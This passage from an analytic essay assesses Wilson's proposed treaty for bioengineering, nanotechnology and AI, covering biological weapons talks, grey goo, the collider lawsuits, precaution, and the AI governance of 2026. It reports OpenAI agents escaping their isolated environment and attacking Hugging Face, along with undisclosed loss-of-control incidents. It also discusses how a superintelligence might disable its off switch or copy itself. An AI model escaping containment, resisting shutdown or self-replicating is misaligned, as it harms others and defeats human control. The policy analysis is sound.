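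The next summer's session was only a little better. It ended on 21 August with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Governments were considering a further working group on compliance and verification, but had not settled what it would discuss or whether any measures could be legally binding (CBW Events, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of a proposed system for reviewing new science, but reports deep disagreement over export controls on biological materials and technology.

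The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 (CBW Events, 2026). Even a successful session would only send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, so inspections remain a distant prospect.

Rules on made-to-order DNA have developed mainly at the national level. Manufacturers can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer is legitimate. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that make these checks, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, includes recommendations on both DNA screening and laboratory regulation. National rules don't solve the problem Wilson identified, because a customer can look for a supplier in a country without such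 rules.

Scientists have also identified a danger he did not foresee. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control it. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

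Wilson's treaty analysis applies well to mirror bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention would probably not forbid a laboratory from building them out of curiosity, because that is a peaceful purpose. The duties to manage modified organisms might apply, but they do not include a ban.

### Nanomaterials already on sale

Most nanotechnology on sale consists of ordinary substances in extremely small pieces. Wilson's examples include sunscreen, tennis rackets and stain-resistant trousers. Materials behave differently at this scale. Gold, for instance, changes colour and melts at a different temperature. Manufacturers find this useful, but a substance known to be safe in larger pieces may be toxic as a nanoparticle. Nanoparticles may also enter lungs and blood vessels more easily.

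Wilson thinks nanomaterials might cause a global catastrophe but not extinction, because toxic products are unlikely to kill everyone or ruin human life permanently. This is one of his more careful judgements, but he has no evidence that any particular material could kill millions.

Regulators have since treated nanomaterials as a chemical safety problem. Since 2020, the European Union has required companies to supply specific data on the nanoscale forms of the chemicals they register. There is still no global treaty on nanomaterials, but it is not obvious that they need one, because a product such as a toxic sunscreen does not copy itself and a country can ban it on its own.

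### Grey goo and hidden weapons

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology imagined tiny machines that could build almost any product atom by atom. A single machine would make too little to be useful, so Wilson expected engineers to design machines that copied themselves. If the copying got out of control, the machines might consume everything around them and turn the Earth into "grey goo".

Eric Drexler's 1986 book, which Wilson cites for a different danger, describes a hypothetical machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, the number of machines would have doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion. Hughes cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that such machines could consume all living matter in about a week.

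But the machines can keep doubling only while they have enough energy and raw material. Hughes also reports Freitas's finding that runaway machines would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Engineers could design the machines to need a substance that does not occur in nature. Drexler himself later argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so making grey goo would have to be a deliberate and difficult project. Wilson acknowledges that some people think runaway copying is extremely unlikely but does not explain their reasons.

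The critics Wilson mentions worry more about weapons. Citing Robert Pinson's 2004 law article *Is Nanotechnology Prohibited by the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions?*, he repeats its claim that nanotechnology could produce weapons that were hard to find and more destructive than anything in existing arsenals, including nuclear bombs. This was a forecast, since no such weapon existed and nobody knew how to build one.

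If the forecast is right, concealment would be a serious problem for a treaty, because governments that could not check whether their rivals were cheating would be tempted to build the weapons first. Pinson feared an arms race, but he also warned that a ban might leave rogue states with a monopoly. Wilson uses both points to argue for a treaty that includes every state. Universal membership would not solve the detection problem, however, because a government could join and still build the weapons in secret.

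Wilson cites Pinson's article several times but never discusses the question in its title. The answer probably depends on how a weapon does its damage. Both conventions cover the agents they ban however they are made, so they would still apply if a nanomachine assembled anthrax or nerve gas for an attack. A tiny device that cut tissue or blocked arteries would be harder to bring under either convention, because it would not be a biological agent in the usual sense and the chemical convention defines toxic chemicals by their chemical action on living things. Wilson's description of nanotechnology as "essentially unregulated" is therefore too sweeping for some weapons but fair for others.

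Nobody has publicly demonstrated a self-copying nanorobot or a general-purpose factory that builds products atom by atom. Wilson expected such technology within "the coming few decades", so his forecast could still come true. For now, inspectors would have nothing to inspect, and a treaty would have to define a weapon that no one has yet designed.

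## Courts, precaution and one treaty for all three

Wilson doubts that people who fear a technology that no treaty covers could stop it by going to court. His evidence comes from the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started up near Geneva in September 2008. A few critics feared that its collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would turn the planet into more of itself.

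### The collider in court

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and several American agencies to keep the Large Hadron Collider switched off. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), it held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because he had shown only "potential adverse consequences" rather than the required "credible threat of harm".

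Wilson objects that this test ignores the size of the harm. A tiny chance of a broken window and an equally tiny chance of the end of the world would both fail it. He concludes that American courts are almost closed to anyone worried about a remote catastrophe.

The case is a weaker test than Wilson suggests. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), which reprints the decision, gives a further reason for the dismissal that Wilson leaves out. The US government did not control the collider, so Wagner had sued the wrong party. Wilson's European examples are better tests. Germany's Constitutional Court called the disaster theories unsubstantiated, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request without giving reasons.

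American judges can stop activities that endanger life. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, quotes a 1946 ruling on coal mining under a railway, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But it is hard for a judge to tell a real danger from an imaginary one, as with the fear that CERN's particle collider could make a black hole. Half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, and all five members of its safety group came from its own theory division. The argument that the collider was safe also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists found that CERN's might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned the theory. In 2008 it turned to evidence from the survival of certain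 stars.

Like Johnson, Wilson distrusts scientists who assess their own experiments, and he sensibly wants independent assessment to be compulsory. He is careless, though, with the numbers he uses to argue that CERN was overconfident. He says Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the risk of disaster between one in 10,000 and one in a million, but the paper he cites contains no such estimate.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, are interested in what a very low estimate is worth when the argument behind it may be wrong. They split the probability of disaster into two parts:

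P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

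Ord and colleagues then asked how safe the collider would have to be if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They stressed that these numbers were illustrations. Wilson's range probably comes from Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. A correction to that article gives Ord's personal estimate, which has an upper end of one in 10,000.

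Wilson sets this range beside a figure of one in 50 million, which he attributes to Martin Rees. Practical Ethics' *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* presents the same figure as the calculated odds for strangelets alone. Wilson is therefore probably comparing the odds of one scenario, assuming the physics is right, with a personal guess about every scenario, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts disagreed about the same question.

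### Suing over a machine that nobody has built

If Wagner's case had gone further, he would have needed expert witnesses. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal judges decide whether expert evidence is scientific enough to admit. Wilson focuses on two of the factors they consider, whether the theory can be tested and whether scientists generally accept it. Nobody can safely test a theory of extinction, and those who warn of remote disasters are usually in a minority. Wilson makes the standard sound a little stricter than it is, because *Daubert* treats these factors as flexible and dropped an older rule that made general acceptance decisive.

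A suit over superintelligent AI would have gone badly in 2012. The plaintiff could not have named a project close to building it, so a judge would probably have found no credible threat. The plaintiff's experts could have offered Yudkowsky's reasoning about machines that pursue the wrong goal, but no experimental evidence. A suit over self-copying nanorobots would have rested on competing calculations, because nobody had a nanorobot to test.

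The AI suit would do better today, though the nanotechnology suit would not. Researchers can now test whether AI agents break out of a controlled environment, although they cannot test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Expert opinion has also shifted. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That falls short of general acceptance but is far more support than the collider's critics had. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny".

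California's suit against OpenAI avoids most of these problems because it concerns an attack that has already happened. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges in its complaint that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

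Bonta relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights a community shares. An attorney general can bring such claims for the public, so Bonta, unlike Wagner, doesn't have to show a personal injury. The penalties are small. At $2,500 per violation, a thousand violations by each of the two defendants would cost $5 million in total. The court orders Bonta wants could matter much more, because they would force OpenAI to change how it works.

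The nuisance claim also concerns future harm, because Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure at risk. If he wins, courts will have shown that they can act on an AI danger before it becomes a catastrophe, though only after a smaller accident.

### When the treaty would apply

Wilson wants a treaty that applies before any accident. He notes that the UN climate convention contains a weak form of precaution, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay but are not obliged to act. He prefers the binding form in the treaty on trade in endangered species (CITES), which requires governments that are unsure to act in the best interests of the species.

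Wilson would require precaution when there are "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeds an acceptable level, a phrase he takes from a European Commission paper of 2000. An international body of experts would decide when the available data met this standard. For example, Wilson imagines swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found grounds for concern, every government would have to regulate the robots or even prohibit them, and the developers would have to rebut the concern before they could continue.

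The precautionary principle would have been hard to trigger for AI in 2012, when the data consisted of forecasts and thought experiments. The Hugging Face attack would probably be enough today, at least for agents with hacking skills. It is harder to see how a developer could then meet the burden of proof. The maker of a dangerous virus could show that a vaccine works, but there is no agreed test for the safety of a superintelligent machine, and good behaviour in a weaker machine may not carry over to a stronger one. Shifting the burden would therefore amount to a ban until somebody invented a convincing test. That may be the right policy, but it is much more drastic than the regulation Wilson says he wants, which would not stifle beneficial uses.

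Wilson suggests two fallbacks for risks whose probability nobody can work out. Under the first, borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the experts could order steps against an extremely bad worst case, however unlikely, if the cost was modest and did not take money from other crucial needs. Under the second, they could restrict the technology until scientists showed how to keep any harm below the level of a global catastrophe. For superintelligent AI, the first might require a safety device but could hardly justify halting a whole industry, while the second could halt it for decades. Wilson does not explain how the experts should choose between them.

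His only rule specific to AI, part of this fallback, would require an approved failsafe for any superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons. The rule seems inexpensive and sensible, but it would exempt a mediocre program in charge of missiles, a danger Wilson himself lists. "Indirect" control might also cover almost any superintelligence that could hack into a military network, or almost none if it meant only control that somebody had granted.

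The failsafe might also not work on the AI it is meant to stop. Druzin and colleagues point out that a superintelligent AI might disable its own off switch because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. It might also copy itself across the internet, leaving no single switch to use. The European Union's AI Act already requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems, but Druzin and colleagues doubt how effective such measures would be. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, which are the ones Wilson most wanted to have a failsafe.

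### Laboratory rules for software

The rest of the treaty has few examples from AI.

| Mechanism | What Wilson proposes | Where his examples come from |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Duties that start at "reasonable grounds for concern", with a fallback for unknowable risks | Nanotechnology (oil-seeking robots), AI (the failsafe), bioengineering (limits on making lethal viruses until a vaccine exists) |
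| Expert body | Power to issue permits, bans and safety rules, which a vote of member states could override | Mostly existing institutions, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency |
| Courts | National "science courts" or an international court open to citizens | The collider, which is none of the three |
| Public participation | Public events, comment periods and observers at treaty meetings | CITES |
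| Duties on scientists | Training, a code of conduct and an obligation to report colleagues | Bioengineering (work on engineered viruses), with lawyers' associations as the model |
| Laboratory security | Registration, inspection, minimum safety levels and limits on the number of laboratories | Bioengineering (dangerous pathogens, DNA-making machines) |
| Publication review | Power to make scientists remove sensitive details | Bioengineering (the H5N1 papers, the 1918 flu genome) |

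Some of the laboratory rules would work quite well for AI. Companies could register large computing sites, give notice of dangerous tests and open their records to inspectors. If Bonta's figures are right, inspection would have revealed dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Wilson also wants equal rules for private and government-funded research, which suits AI because private companies do so much of the research. Protection against theft matters in both fields, since a stolen model is as easy to copy as a stolen genome.

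Containment methods designed for viruses would work less well for AI. A high-security laboratory keeps a virus behind filters and airlocks, and the virus does not look for a way around them. OpenAI's agents, however, found a way out of their isolated environment. Inspectors would have to keep rechecking an AI laboratory's containment against what the newest model could do. Scientists can also study a virus without releasing it, whereas companies build AI to run on other people's computers and act for them, so rules on training and testing would cover only part of the danger.

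Publication review has a similar limit. Wilson would let scientists publish after removing the sensitive details, but with AI the sensitive item may be the model itself. A company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot later recall it or remove the dangerous part.

### One treaty or several

Wilson favours one treaty for all three technologies, even though the mechanisms fit them unevenly. His first reason is that the fields will merge, and an AI result from November 2026 supports him. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that some of the proteins bound to their targets, with successes for all five targets tried, although specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News,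 in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), put the success rate at about 11 per cent. The result is close to Wilson's example of an AI that invents technologies using biology. Most proteins are also a few nanometres across, so a designed one might count as nanotechnology under his definition.

DNA manufacturers' checks might miss a new design from an AI, because it might not match any known dangerous organism. The people who write the screening rules therefore need advice from people who understand AI. This is a good reason for regulators to cooperate, but it does not require a common treaty, because a biological agreement could update its own screening rules.

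Wilson's argument that researchers could move to unregulated states is stronger. He gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. A treaty must include nearly every country to prevent this, but three separate treaties could achieve that just as well as one. Fewer countries might even join a combined treaty, since a government that objected to the AI rules would have to reject the virus rules too.

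Flexibility is the best reason for a single treaty. Wilson wants member states to be able to add a new technology by a majority or two-thirds vote that binds everyone, and he cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a model. But that protocol uses binding votes to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Wilson's proposal would therefore require governments to give up much more control than the Montreal Protocol does.

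In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (2013), Wilson and Baum thought AI fell outside the mandates of both the World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme, and suggested that a new international body might be the best option. They also acknowledged that governments suffered from "treaty fatigue", because some lacked the resources to administer more treaties and others disliked international law.

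Lerner (2018) argues in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* that global governance would be a mistake even if it were feasible. He says its supporters infer a need for global institutions from the word "global" in "global catastrophic threats", without looking closely at how varied the threats are. In his view, nation-states are more accountable to the public, competition between them has advantages, and a powerful world authority might itself endanger humanity.

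His point about variety applies to Wilson's treaty, as the table suggests. His point about accountability is serious too, because Wilson's experts could ban a technology everywhere unless a majority or two-thirds of member states overruled them. But competition helps only against some threats. It helps when several countries separately try to deflect an asteroid, because one success saves everybody. With a lethal virus, each additional country that keeps it in its own laboratory adds another chance of a failure that could harm everybody, so Wilson has the better argument on engineered pathogens. AI resembles the virus if one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, but people still dispute whether one could.

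### The law that exists instead

No government has proposed anything quite like Wilson's treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) predicted that AI would instead get a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different jobs, and so far that prediction looks right.

The strongest powers are regional. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). This partly solves Wilson's problem of companies moving abroad to escape regulation, because they must still obey the rules if they want European customers. It does much less about a laboratory that doesn't release its most dangerous model.

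In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is closer to Wilson's subject but is only a declaration. Six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*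 (2026).

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI, without a new treaty. They base this partly on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law because it appears in many agreements on the environment, health and trade. They also rely on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that governments must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and in a case against Australia it considered harm that rising seas could cause in 10 to 15 years. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. If the same duty covers AI, governments would have to license and supervise private developers and could be responsible for deaths abroad.

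The authors cite the main evidence against their own position. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and some scholars confine it to the environment. In a case about police protection, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to life. Wilson's reading of the climate convention is also a problem for them. He thinks its wording only removes an excuse for inaction, and they rely partly on similar wording in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They need court decisions and human rights law to turn that wording into a duty, and the cases they use concern familiar hazards such as floods and pollution.

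Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, they leave open what form regulation should take, so the duty would be about as vague as the biodiversity convention's duty to manage modified organisms. China has also never ratified the covenant that the Human Rights Committee interprets, so a duty based on that covenant would not bind one of the leading AI powers.
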